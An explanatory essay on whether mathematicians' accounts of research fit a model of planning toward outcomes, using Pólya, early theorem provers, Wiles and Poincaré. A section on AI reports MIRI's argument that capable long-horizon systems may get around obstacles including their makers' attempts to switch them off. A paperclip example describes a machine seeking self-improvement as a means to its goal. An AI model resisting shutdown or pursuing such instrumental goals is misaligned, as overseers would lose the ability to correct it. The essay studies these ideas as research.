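# How mathematicians say they do research, and whether it is planning toward outcomes

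## What planning toward outcomes means, and why mathematics is a test of it

For well over a century, mathematicians have used lectures, memoirs, letters and, lately, blog posts to describe how they find new mathematics. Their accounts disagree. Some report searching deliberately for a proof by breaking the problem into smaller ones. Others report ideas that came to them on a walk, or years of playing with examples without a theorem in mind. The disagreement matters for understanding thinking in general, because it concerns whether mathematicians make discoveries by predicting where each step will lead and choosing their steps accordingly.

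In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described people who deliberate as working back from an end, through the means to it, until they reach the first thing they must do. He compared this to the analysis of a geometrical construction, but added in the same sentence that "mathematical investigations aren't deliberations". He held that people deliberate about what their own actions can bring about, and no action changes the properties of a square. So a geometer and a planner may reason in the same way, though only the planner is deciding what to do.

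### What a research mathematician produces

Mathematicians work with precise statements, such as "the sum of two odd numbers is always even." They call a statement a conjecture if they have reason to believe it but nobody has settled it. A conjecture becomes a theorem when someone proves it with an argument that covers every case at once. The statement about odd numbers has a short proof. Any odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so two odd numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even whatever a and b are. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a statement, as 9 does for "every odd number above 1 is prime." The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that finding a counterexample is a different sort of job from finding a proof, because the searcher can keep guessing until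 one object works.

Few theorems that interest professional mathematicians have one-line proofs. Most need lemmas, which are intermediate results that help prove another result. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, describes a common pattern in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. To show that everything with property P also has property Q, a mathematician may look for a property R that follows from P and implies Q. The mathematician has to invent R, which may require a new definition. A definition fixes what a word such as "continuous" means, and therefore what anyone can say with it. When enough definitions and theorems about one kind of object are connected, mathematicians call them a theory.

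A mathematician can understand why a statement is true and still be far from proving it. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Gowers feels that he understands pretty well why it holds, because a plausible model that treats the primes as random implies it, and computer calculations agree closely with the model. Mathematicians have had that understanding for a century or so, but it would be of limited help to anyone seriously trying to prove the conjecture. He writes that the question in the researcher's mind is often "What could a proof of S be like?", where S is the statement. That sounds like a planner's question, since it is about something the mathematician wants to create. It is harder to tell whether people answer it by forecasting.

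### Choosing by forecast

The model of planning at issue comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the model. A consequentialist reasoner "selects policies on the basis of their predicted consequences". To do that, it must forecast the outcome of each possible action, rank the outcomes, and output the action whose outcome ranks highest. The entry's example is an imaginary machine that ranks futures by how many paperclips they contain. Offered a chance to improve its own intelligence, the machine accepts because it forecasts that this will lead to more paperclips, although it places no value on intelligence itself.

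Yudkowsky uses "consequentialist" to describe how a system picks its actions, moral or otherwise. The word can also refer to an ethical theory, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences, so "consequentialist planning" is less likely to be misunderstood.

Forecasts are usually uncertain, and a bare ranking of outcomes then gives too little to go on. Decision theorists use expected utility instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as follows:

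EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is an act and o is one of its possible outcomes. P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. U(o), the utility of o, is a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. The sign Σ means adding up probability times utility for every possible outcome. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

A planner who faces uncertainty has to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, being wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather, while leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is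 the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

No mathematician calculates this sum while working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents expected utility as a theory of how people ought to choose, and says that it predicts their actual choices badly in many situations. So the formula has to serve as an idealisation. We can reasonably ask whether a mathematician's thinking includes something like P, an estimate of how likely an approach is to lead to a proof, and something like U, a sense of what the proof would be worth. But if every inclination to try one thing before another counts as a hidden forecast, then all thought is planning by definition, and no evidence could bear on whether mathematicians plan.

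There are two standard ways to find a plan, lookahead and backward chaining. Suppose somebody wants milk at ten to nine in the evening. Lookahead starts from the steps available now and works out where each would lead before the person takes any of them. Walking to the corner shop takes a quarter of an hour and the shop shuts at nine, so the person would arrive too late. Driving to the supermarket would get them milk. Backward chaining starts from the goal and works back to a step the person can take now. Being in an open shop would let them buy milk, and driving to the supermarket would get them there. To drive, they need the car keys, which are in a coat in the hall. They can fetch the coat at once, so the chain stops there. Getting the keys is a subgoal because the person wants them only as a means to getting milk.

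Gowers's search for a property R between P and Q resembles backward chaining, with a lemma in place of the car keys. But the shopper knows that the keys exist and what they do, while the mathematician may have no candidate for R and no assurance that a useful one exists. The mathematician therefore has much less basis for predicting that a given lemma will lead to the proof.

### Mechanism, behaviour and the scope of a goal

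When people argue about planning, in humans or in machines, they often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first, about mechanism, is whether the process calculates ahead. The second, about behaviour, is whether it reliably reaches its goal, however it works inside. The third is what the goal is about, since a system may pursue a proof with great persistence and have no aims for the world outside mathematics.

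The clearest behavioural definition comes from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about inner states or feelings of desire. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, a blender spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people would start to talk about this one's goals, and they could do so without any theory of what was going on inside it.

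Wanting in this sense can exist, to a small degree, without lookahead. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in all sorts of weather without predicting, searching through possible actions or learning. If its thermometer sticks at 67, it runs the heater forever. Arbital uses the word "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that act as if they had forecast the results when they have not. A program that has learned the video game Pong may repeat the moves that won before, which works as long as the game stays the same.

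One way to tell whether someone is planning or acting from habit is to change the circumstances. A driver who knows the street map can work out a new route, but one who has only memorised "sharp left at the gas station" will get lost. This test is harder to apply to mathematicians. Every research problem is new to some degree, but a professional has thousands of practised moves to try on it, and nobody knows how far someone could get with that many moves and no planning.

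A system can also calculate ahead and still miss the outcome. Leela Chess Zero is one of the strongest chess engines. One part of it, the policy network, proposes a move directly from the position on the board, and earlier research had found that this network represents future moves internally. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that each layer of the network would have chosen if the calculation had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which a middle layer had the winning move but the full network chose another. The lookahead was working normally in these positions, and in 97 per cent of them the part of the network that estimates winning chances rated the position after the winning move more highly than the one after the move chosen. A learned preference for safe play, strongest in the late layers, overrode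 the calculation. When the researchers pushed the network against that preference, they recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. Such a preference is a heuristic, a learned tendency to favour steps that look promising without calculating where they lead. Mathematicians have heuristics too, and may follow them against their own calculations.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict standard for evidence that a language model plans. Language models write one word or piece of a word at a time, so a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it gets to "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if something inside it represents the later word and causes both that word and the earlier wording that prepares for it. Among the open Qwen-3 models they studied, the smallest always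 wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. That model had internal features for "accountant", and switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely. Even the large models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets, where a writer has to plan over a whole line.

They insist on causes because a process can have a predictable outcome without planning toward it. Anyone could predict from its insides what a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on will do, yet the program plans nothing. Similarly, a train of thought that ended in a theorem may not have been caused by a forecast of the theorem, even if an onlooker could have guessed where it would end. Researchers can delete a language model's representation of the accountant and watch what changes, but nobody can do that to a mathematician's idea of a lemma. The human evidence consists of mathematicians'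 own reports, usually given afterwards, and a smaller number of studies in which researchers watched people at work.

Goals differ in scope. A mathematical goal concerns a mathematical object, such as a proof or a counterexample, while a world goal concerns the state of the physical or social world, such as having milk in the fridge or getting a professorship. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case about AI, uses the chess program Stockfish as a clear example of goal-oriented behaviour, because Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does and revises its plans at every obstacle. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on an internet forum, objects that no argument leads from a program that wins in a narrow domain to one that tries to win in the real world. A commenter replied that nobody expects Stockfish to leave the chessboard, and that the fear is of an AI that acts in the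 world as relentlessly as Stockfish plays within the rules of chess. The reply seems right, but it leaves open whether an AI doing a given kind of work must have the world as its domain.

Mathematics is a mixed case because a goal can concern only abstract objects, yet pursuing it can take a fair amount of action in the world. For example, someone who wants to prove a theorem about primes reads papers, questions colleagues, runs programs and keeps mornings free of meetings.

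### Why the answer bears on AI

Much of the case for worrying about advanced AI rests on a claim about what hard thinking requires. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Soares argues that because the world is large and keeps disrupting plans, whoever reaches a distant target must notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to pursuing the same target. He concludes that a machine that can do long and difficult work will have this ability, and may use it on obstacles its makers never intended, including their attempts to switch it off. He adds that the machine's targets may differ from the ones it was trained on.

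Arbital also argues that it is hard to remove the planning from an AI and keep it useful. Even a machine that only answers questions might have to choose "on a consequential basis what thoughts to think about". Mathematicians are relevant here because choosing what to think about is most of what they do. In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued over whether an AI could do outstanding intellectual work without the dangerous kind of planning.

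If mathematicians get their results by forecasting and ranking outcomes, it seems hard to build a machine that matches them without that ability, though the machine might still apply it only to proofs. If they work in some other way, then at least one kind of very hard thinking doesn't require planning toward outcomes. Mathematics suits the test because its problems can take years, a finished proof can be checked, and the goal need not concern the world. Machines now provide examples too. Gowers reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

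Mathematics also challenges one part of Soares's account, in which an agent that drops its target to chase "some new shiny thing" is failing. By that measure, a mathematician who sets out to prove one theorem, gets distracted and proves a different one has failed, even though the second theorem may be the best work of their career. But perhaps mathematicians plan such detours for what they may learn from them.

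Mathematicians' accounts of their research can be read in three competing ways. The first is that research is a search directed at a goal, in which the mathematician breaks the goal into subgoals and chooses steps that seem likely to reach it. The second is that ideas combine unconsciously, and a trained sense of fit selects the few that reach awareness. The third is that mathematicians explore in order to understand, and theorems follow from that understanding. Collas (2026) takes a view close to the third in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describing theorems and proofs as the residue of the work and human understanding as its product.

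## The first view: research is a search directed at a goal

On the simplest reading, mathematicians work toward a proof the way the shopper looks for the car keys to get milk. People who hold this view claim that the result mathematicians want determines which steps are worth considering, and that mathematicians choose among those steps by judging which are likely to lead to it.

### Working backwards

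In about AD 300, the Greek geometer Pappus described a method of working backward from the goal, which he called analysis. In the paraphrase that George Pólya gives in *How to Solve It* (1945), a handbook for students and teachers, the geometer assumes that the thing sought is already found and asks what it could follow from, then what that could follow from, and so on back to something known. Synthesis takes the same steps in reverse. Pólya equates analysis with devising a plan and synthesis with carrying it out.

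Pólya illustrates this with a puzzle. Someone has to bring exactly six quarts of water from a river with only a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail. Most people start filling and emptying the pails to see what turns up. Pólya starts from the end, with six quarts in the large pail. A person could get there by pouring three quarts from the full large pail into the small one, if the small one already held one quart. The problem is now to get one quart, which is what remains in a full large pail after the person fills the small pail from it twice, emptying the small one into the river each time. They pour that quart into the small pail, refill the large pail and top up the small one from it, which leaves six quarts in the large pail.

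The last step in the backward reasoning is to notice that nine minus two fours is one. Pólya admits that people rarely notice this unless they have already come across it while playing around with the pails. So even in his model example, the backward reasoning succeeds partly because of earlier aimless pouring.

Pólya calls the one-quart problem an auxiliary problem, meaning one that someone works on in the hope that it will help with another. A second example comes from solving x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0. Substituting y for x² gives an easier equation, y² − 13y + 36 = 0. Its solutions are y = 4 and y = 9, so x is 2, −2, 3 or −3.

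An auxiliary problem takes time away from the original one, and that time may be lost if it leads nowhere. Pólya therefore tells the solver to use judgement in choosing one, which seems much like the forecast in the planning model. His clearest case is a pair of theorems, that a triangle with three equal sides has angles of 60 degrees and that a triangle with three equal angles does too. Each follows from the other, but a solver can foresee that the second will be easier to prove because it concerns only angles. Some of his other reasons for choosing an auxiliary problem are hardly forecasts. The problem may have aesthetic appeal, or it may just be new, when the solver is tired of the original and has run out of approaches.

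Pólya advises varying the problem if no auxiliary problem comes to mind. Suppose the task is to construct a trapezoid from the lengths of its four sides, where a is the longer parallel side, c is the shorter one, and b and d are the other two sides. The solver can ask what happens as c changes. If c shrinks to zero, the figure becomes a triangle, which suggests drawing a triangle inside the trapezoid. That attempt fails because the solver knows only two sides of the triangle. If c grows until it equals a, the figure becomes a parallelogram. Drawing that parallelogram adds a triangle to the trapezoid, with sides b, d and a − c. The solver knows all three lengths, so they can construct this triangle and then complete the trapezoid. Pólya points out that the failed attempt was useful because it introduced the idea of using a triangle.

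The solver in this example changes c because they are stuck, not because they predict that it will help. They then use the goal to judge the result. This is still a directed search, but it involves little forecasting.

*How to Solve It* is a book of advice, and its exercises have solutions that fit on a page or two. It shows that working backwards is possible and teachable, but not that researchers spend most of their time doing it. Pólya quotes a stronger claim from the logician Bernard Bolzano (1781–1848), who set out to state the rules of investigation that all able people follow, mostly without being aware of it. If Bolzano was right, a mathematician who remembers no plan may have had one anyway. That possibility also makes the first view harder to refute from testimony, so its supporters need other evidence.

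### The Logic Theorist

In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, a computer program designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started from the theorem it had to prove. To prove B, it could look for a known result of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it could look for a known result "A implies B" and then try to prove "B implies C". The second method is a mechanical version of Gowers's search for a property between the one he starts with and the one he wants.

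Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems of the book, and it proved 38. Most of the failures happened because it ran out of time or memory. For theorem 2.85, it found a new proof that was better than its inventors had expected, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, which states that if "P or Q" is false then P is false. Its inventors estimated that an automatic procedure that produced proofs without being guided by the goal would need thousands of years.

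In their next program, the General Problem Solver, they made the strategy explicit and called it means-ends analysis. The program repeatedly compares what it has with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it cannot apply the operation yet, it sets a subgoal of making the operation possible. Suppose it starts with "R, and if not P then Q" and the goal is "Q or P, and R". R is on the wrong side, so the program applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". It also has an "if" where the goal has an "or", so it applies a rule that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping P and Q then produces the goal.

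In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, the logician Hao Wang (1960) thought that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made their selective methods look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. In the summer of 1958 he had written a program for an IBM 704 that proved the same 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most of it spent on input and output. The program took about three seconds to prove theorem 2.45 and six to prove theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had given up on after 23 minutes.

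His own program also worked backwards. To derive "not P" from "not (P or Q)", it is enough to derive "P or Q" from P, which is immediate. Each backward step followed a fixed rule that removed one logical word, such as "not" or "or", so the program never had to estimate which subgoal was promising. The problem kept shrinking until the program could determine the answer directly. Wang had shown that a process can be directed at a goal throughout without forecasting anything.

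That result does not carry over to most of mathematics. Wang's method works because this part of logic has a decision procedure, a routine that always settles every question in it. He acknowledged that proofs elsewhere usually depend on shortcuts, which people find by "intuition, insight, experience" and other things that are hard to imitate. He also tried a program with no theorem to aim at. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 propositions and stored roughly 1,000 as theorems, but he was disappointed because its tests for triviality were too crude to remove the dull ones. A target would have been one way to pick out the useful theorems, though a better test of what is interesting might have been another.

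### "To be chosen later"

In the same August 2026 post in which he asks what a proof could be like, Gowers describes how human mathematicians search. He lists ways of finding an object with some required property. A few take little foresight, such as trying out a stock of standard examples. In others, the mathematician uses the goal to build the object. They call it x, say almost nothing about it at first, perhaps only that it is "to be chosen later", and start proving that it has the property. When the proof can't continue unless x satisfies some condition, they add that condition and carry on. Computer scientists call such an x a metavariable. By the end, the conditions may leave only a narrow class of objects to look through, or even give the answer outright.

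A short proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 shows how this works. The first few such primes are 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23. It is enough to show that every finite list p₁, p₂, …, pₖ of such primes leaves one out, so the task is to find a missing one. There is no convenient formula for one, but every whole number above 1 has prime factors, so the missing prime might be a factor of some number N, to be chosen later.

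N needs a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. An odd prime leaves either 1 or 3. Two numbers that leave remainder 1 have a product that also leaves 1, because

(4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1.

So if all the prime factors of N left remainder 1, N would too. If N leaves remainder 3, it is odd, so its prime factors are also odd. They cannot all leave remainder 1, so at least one leaves remainder 3. The first condition on N is therefore that it leaves remainder 3.

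The factor also has to be new, which it will be if none of the primes on the list divides N. One way to guarantee this is to require, as a second condition, that N be one more or one less than a multiple of p₁p₂…pₖ. Any prime on the list that divided N would then also divide the difference between N and that multiple, which is 1, and no prime divides 1.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the product plus 1, so that is the natural thing to try. It fails here. The primes on the list are all odd, so their product is odd, and adding 1 gives an even number, which cannot leave remainder 3. The failure suggests the repair, because one less than a multiple of 4 always leaves remainder 3. Multiplying the product by 4 and subtracting 1 meets both conditions:

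N = 4p₁p₂…pₖ − 1.

This N leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so it has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 3. None of the listed primes divides N, so that factor is not on the list. Hence no finite list is complete, which proves the claim. For example, if the list is 3, 7 and 11, then N is 923, which is 13 × 71, and 71 is the new prime that leaves remainder 3. Other choices of N also meet the conditions, such as 2p₁p₂…pₖ + 1.

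A textbook would probably open with "Let N = 4p₁p₂…pₖ − 1" and leave readers to wonder how anyone thought of it. Pólya complains that readers feel cheated when an author produces a trick like this without giving a motive. The motive here comes entirely from working backward, since every feature of N is there because the conclusion requires it. Yet nobody listed candidates for N and ranked them by where they would lead. The only uncertain choice was to look for the new prime among the factors of another number, and anyone who knows Euclid's proof can borrow that idea.

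Another of Gowers's methods for finding an object with property Q is to try to prove that no such object exists. The attempt may turn up a property R that would rule Q out. Any object with Q must then lack R, which narrows the search, and an object without R is sometimes easier to find. Occasionally the attempted proof leads directly to an example. The expression n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, and someone might look for a larger n for which it is not. They could try to prove that it is always prime by writing it as n(n + 1) + 41 and ruling out any common factor of the two parts. But when n is 40, both parts are multiples of 41, and the total is 41 × 41.

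Gowers also gives an example from his own research on graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. A complete graph has a line between every two points, and a triangle-free graph has no three points all joined to each other. Gowers wanted to know how few triangle-free graphs can cover all the lines of a complete graph with n points. An easy construction needs about log₂ n of them, and a cleverer one needs about 14 per cent fewer. He hoped for a number that grows more slowly than any multiple of log n.

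A mathematician can work out something about such graphs before finding any. Suppose that k graphs cover all the lines, and that the points of each graph can be coloured with at most c colours so that joined points always differ. Every point then has a list of k colours, one from each graph. No two points have the same list, because some graph joins them and so gives them different colours. There are only cᵏ possible lists, so n is at most cᵏ, and k is at least log n divided by log c. If c stays fixed, k grows at least as fast as a multiple of log n. The graphs Gowers wanted must therefore need more and more colours as n grows, and he could ignore any that didn't.

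He turned out to be working in the right direction, but he did not solve the problem. OpenAI announced a solution in August 2026. Working out what properties an object must have can greatly narrow a search and still leave it too large for the person doing it.

### How much a lemma saves

A long search needs subgoals. Suppose a proof takes 10 steps and there are 30 possible moves at every step, which gives 30¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, sequences of moves to check. A computer that checked a million a second would need almost 19 years. Now suppose the mathematician knows a correct lemma that the proof reaches after five steps. They can search separately for the five steps from the assumptions to the lemma and the five from the lemma to the theorem. Each search covers 30⁵ sequences, for a total of about 4.9 × 10⁷, and the same computer finishes in 49 seconds. With four lemmas, one after every second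 step, there are five searches of 900 sequences each, or 4,500 in all.

A proposed lemma can be worth testing even if such forecasts are usually wrong. The full search is about 12 million times as long as the two short ones, so a mathematician could test and discard millions of wrong lemmas before it would have been quicker to do without them. This calculation overstates the benefit, because it assumes that proposing a lemma takes no effort and that someone can list the available moves. In real research, thinking of the lemma may be the hardest part. But savings this large are not limited to this example. Logicians have proved that some theorems have short proofs with lemmas but only astronomically long ones without them.

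Gowers also treats research as a search. He describes an example at the end of one branch of an enormous search tree, where brute force and moderate ability together would not reach it. A mathematician with a good enough "nose" for whether they are making progress can still find it, because they can prune most of the branches. He calls this ability mysterious. It is a heuristic, but it depends on having a goal to make progress towards. If Gowers is right, human mathematicians look ahead much less than a chess program does, but rely on the goal at least as much.

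In a 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote that "Human math is very much about goals," because people want to prove subtheorems (lemmas) on the way to proving theorems. He made the remark in an online chat and gave no examples, but the odds against finding a long proof by chance support it. He was referring to goals within mathematics rather than goals about the outside world.

### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

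Andrew Wiles spent eight years pursuing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In about 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Wiles came across the problem in a library book when he was ten. As a graduate student he put it aside, because a person could spend years on it and have nothing to show. He worked instead on elliptic curves, which are the solutions of equations such as y² = x³ − x.

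The two subjects turned out to be connected. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any solution of Fermat's equation would give rise to a very odd elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ). In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that such a curve could not be modular, which means, roughly, that it could not correspond to a highly symmetrical function called a modular form. But according to a conjecture that grew out of the work of Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s, every elliptic curve is modular. A proof of that conjecture, even for only the class of curves that includes Frey's, would show that Frey's curve cannot exist, and so that Fermat was right.

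Wiles began work that summer, as soon as he heard what Ribet had done. The timing is good evidence of a forecast, because he had wanted to prove the theorem since childhood and took it up when there was a route to it through a field he knew. He worked on it for the next seven years, largely in secret. He reduced the conjecture to a comparison between two algebraic structures, and later reduced that to showing that a certain finite group was no larger than a particular number. He first tried to prove this bound with Iwasawa theory, a set of techniques he had known since he was a student. When that failed, he switched to a newer method that Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach had developed.

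Wiles announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993, but it had a gap. While checking the manuscript, Nicholas Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify, because the Kolyvagin–Flach method did not give the bound he needed. Wiles spent about a year trying to repair it, working with his former student Richard Taylor from early 1994. In September 1994, close to giving up, he tried to work out why the method failed. He suddenly saw that the reason for the failure was what he needed to make his abandoned approach through Iwasawa theory work. The proof appeared in 1995 in two papers, one written with Taylor.

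Wiles's work on Fermat's theorem fits Soares's behavioural definition of wanting about as well as anything a mathematician has done. He changed his methods as he met obstacles but kept the same goal. The work also resembles backward chaining, since Fermat's theorem depended on the modularity of certain curves, which depended on the comparison of two structures, which depended on a bound. The sudden insight at the end fits less well, although the goal does explain why he was studying that particular failure. One famous success is also not a fair sample. Over three and a half centuries, many people pursued Fermat's theorem with equal determination and failed to prove it, despite having the same goal.

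### When the concept is missing

Most of those people could not have followed Wiles's route however well they reasoned backwards. Fermat's theorem follows from the modularity of a class of elliptic curves, but a mathematician in 1850 could not have made that a subgoal, because nobody had the concept of a modular elliptic curve. Taniyama and Shimura were studying elliptic curves and modular forms for their own sake, not working backwards from Fermat's theorem, and the connection with Fermat's equation came about 30 years later. The early programs had the same limitation. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist its axioms and rules, and it could only search among combinations of them. The main objection to the first view is that backward chaining can begin only once the right concepts are in place, and that finding them is the harder and more creative part of research.

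Defenders of the view can reply that finding a missing concept can become a subgoal. Pólya imagines a primitive man who wants to cross a creek that has risen overnight. The man remembers crossing another creek on a fallen tree, so he looks for one here and finds none. But many trees stand along the bank, and he wishes one would fall. His new problem is how to bring a tree down across the water. If he solves it, Pólya writes, he may become the inventor of the bridge and the axe. He had neither idea when he started, and would have arrived at both by looking for a way across.

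Something similar happens when someone tries to adapt the proof about primes to those that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. The obvious plan is to choose an N that leaves remainder 1, but this fails because the prime factors of such a number can all leave remainder 3, as in 21 = 3 × 7. The failure shows that the proof needs a kind of number whose odd prime factors all leave remainder 1. Numbers of the form x² + 1 have this property, by a theorem that goes back to Fermat's time. Taking x to be twice the product of the primes on the list gives an N that works. If the list contains only 5, for instance, N is 10² + 1 = 101, a new prime of the right kind. Someone who didn't know the fact about x² + 1 would still know what sort of fact to look for, and could find this one by factorising a few dozen numbers.

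The reply is stronger the more closely the subgoal describes the missing idea. In the primes example, the description is so close that a search through small examples would probably succeed. The man at the creek has a vaguer description, but he can see the trees. For Goldbach's conjecture, Gowers writes that his main task would be to find proof techniques powerful enough to make the existing heuristic argument rigorous. This subgoal would let mathematicians recognise the right technique if they had one, but it gives them very little help in thinking of it.

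## The second view: ideas combine out of sight and a sense of fit selects them

Gowers can describe what a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would have to do, but the description does not give him the proof. People who hold the second view think such missing ideas form when things a mathematician already knows combine unnoticed, and that a combination comes to mind only if its parts fit together in a way a trained mathematician finds satisfying.

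Henri Poincaré, the leading French mathematician of his time, gave the classic statement of this view in a 1908 lecture to the Société de Psychologie in Paris. In the published text, *L'Invention Mathématique*, he tells how he made the discoveries that first brought him fame, then tries to explain them.

### The summer of 1880

In 1879 the Academy of Sciences in Paris offered a prize for an advance in the theory of linear differential equations, which relate a quantity to the rates at which it changes. Poincaré, who was 26 and taught at Caen, entered. According to *Équations différentielles et groupes discontinus, à la Poincaré* (de la Harpe, 2014), he was prompted by a new paper by the German mathematician Lazarus Fuchs, which Charles Hermite showed him in early May 1880.

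The sine function illustrates the problem simply. Each angle z has one sine, x, but each x belongs to many angles, because the sine repeats whenever the angle grows by 2π. Fuchs had divided one solution of a differential equation in x by another, which gave a quantity z with many values for each x. If z is one of these values, the others have the form (az + b)/(cz + d), where a, b, c and d are constants. Poincaré wanted to know when each z has only one x. In those cases x is a function of z, and it repeats more elaborately than the sine, taking the same value at z and at every such (az + b)/(cz + d).

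Both x and z are complex numbers, which mathematicians draw as points in a plane. They already knew of elliptic functions, which repeat in two directions. Such a function divides the plane into equal parallelogram tiles and takes the same values at the same places in each. Poincaré's tiles were made of triangles. If the angles of the triangle are 90, 60 and 30 degrees, which add up to 180, copies of it fill the plane and the function is elliptic. If they are 90, 45 and 30 degrees, which add up to 165, the sides have to be arcs of circles, and the copies fit inside a disc, getting smaller towards the rim. Poincaré called the functions that repeat in this second way Fuchsian.

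Poincaré recalled that he began by trying to prove that Fuchsian functions did not exist. For a fortnight he worked for an hour or two a day, tried a great many combinations and got nowhere. One evening, unusually for him, he drank black coffee and could not sleep. "Ideas rose in crowds," and he felt them collide until pairs locked together. By morning he had established that one class of Fuchsian functions did exist, and writing out the result took only a few hours. Gowers lists trying to prove that an object does not exist among the ways of finding it, but Poincaré seems to have been trying in earnest to prove it, so his fortnight of deliberate work was aimed at the opposite of what he found.

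He described the next step as "perfectly conscious and deliberate". An elliptic function can be written as one infinite series divided by another, and he wanted the same for his new functions. He asked what properties the two series would have if they existed, and then constructed series that had them. This is the method of Pappus, and it resembles the way in which the conditions on N produced N in the proof about primes. In the form that he later published, each series θ satisfies

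θ((az + b)/(cz + d)) = θ(z)(cz + d)ᵐ,

where m is a whole number. Neither series repeats exactly, because each picks up the factor (cz + d)ᵐ on moving from one tile to another. When Poincaré divided one series by another with the same m, the factors cancelled, which left a function that does repeat.

He then left Caen on a geological excursion and, he says, forgot about mathematics. At Coutances, as he put his foot on the step of a horse-drawn omnibus, it came to him that the transformations behind his new functions, which carry z to (az + b)/(cz + d), were the same as the ones in non-Euclidean geometry. He sat down, went on with a conversation and felt "a perfect certainty". He verified the idea only when he got home.

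In the non-Euclidean geometry of Nikolai Lobachevsky, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. A disc can represent this geometry, with straight lines appearing as arcs that meet the rim at right angles and distances being longer than they look. If the disc has radius 1, a point that appears at distance r from the centre is really at distance log((1 + r)/(1 − r)). This distance is about 1.1 for r = 0.5, 2.9 for r = 0.9 and 5.3 for r = 0.99, and the rim is infinitely far away. Measured this way, Poincaré's shrinking triangles are all the same size, and the transformation that carries one triangle to another is a rigid motion, like sliding or turning a floor tile.

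Poincaré needed to know that his tiles covered the disc without overlapping, because an overlap could give one z two values of x. The identification immediately turned this into a question of whether equal triangles with certain angles fill the non-Euclidean plane, which he answered by working out one triangle after another.

Back in Caen he turned to some questions about whole numbers, made little progress and did not suspect any connection with his earlier work. "Disgusted with my failure," he went to the seaside. Walking on the cliffs one morning, he saw, with the same suddenness and certainty, that the arithmetic transformations of indefinite ternary quadratic forms were also those of non-Euclidean geometry. One such form is x² + y² − z². Its value stays the same if you replace x, y and z by x − 2y + 2z, 2x − y + 2z and 2x − 2y + 3z. For example, this substitution turns 3, 4, 5 into 5,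 12, 13, which both give 0, and 1, 1, 1 into 1, 3, 3, which both give 1. Poincaré had realised that such substitutions are also rigid motions of the non-Euclidean plane.

The rest was mostly deliberate. The quadratic forms gave him new families of rigid motions, so there had to be Fuchsian functions he did not yet know. He set out to construct all of them, an effort he compared to a siege, and overcame every difficulty except one, on which the whole result depended. Then he had to leave for military service. One day the solution came to him as he was crossing a boulevard. He waited until his service was over and then wrote the final memoir without any trouble.

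In this account, four ideas came to Poincaré without deliberate effort, during the sleepless night, on the omnibus, on the cliffs and in the street. He did everything else on purpose, including all the checking.

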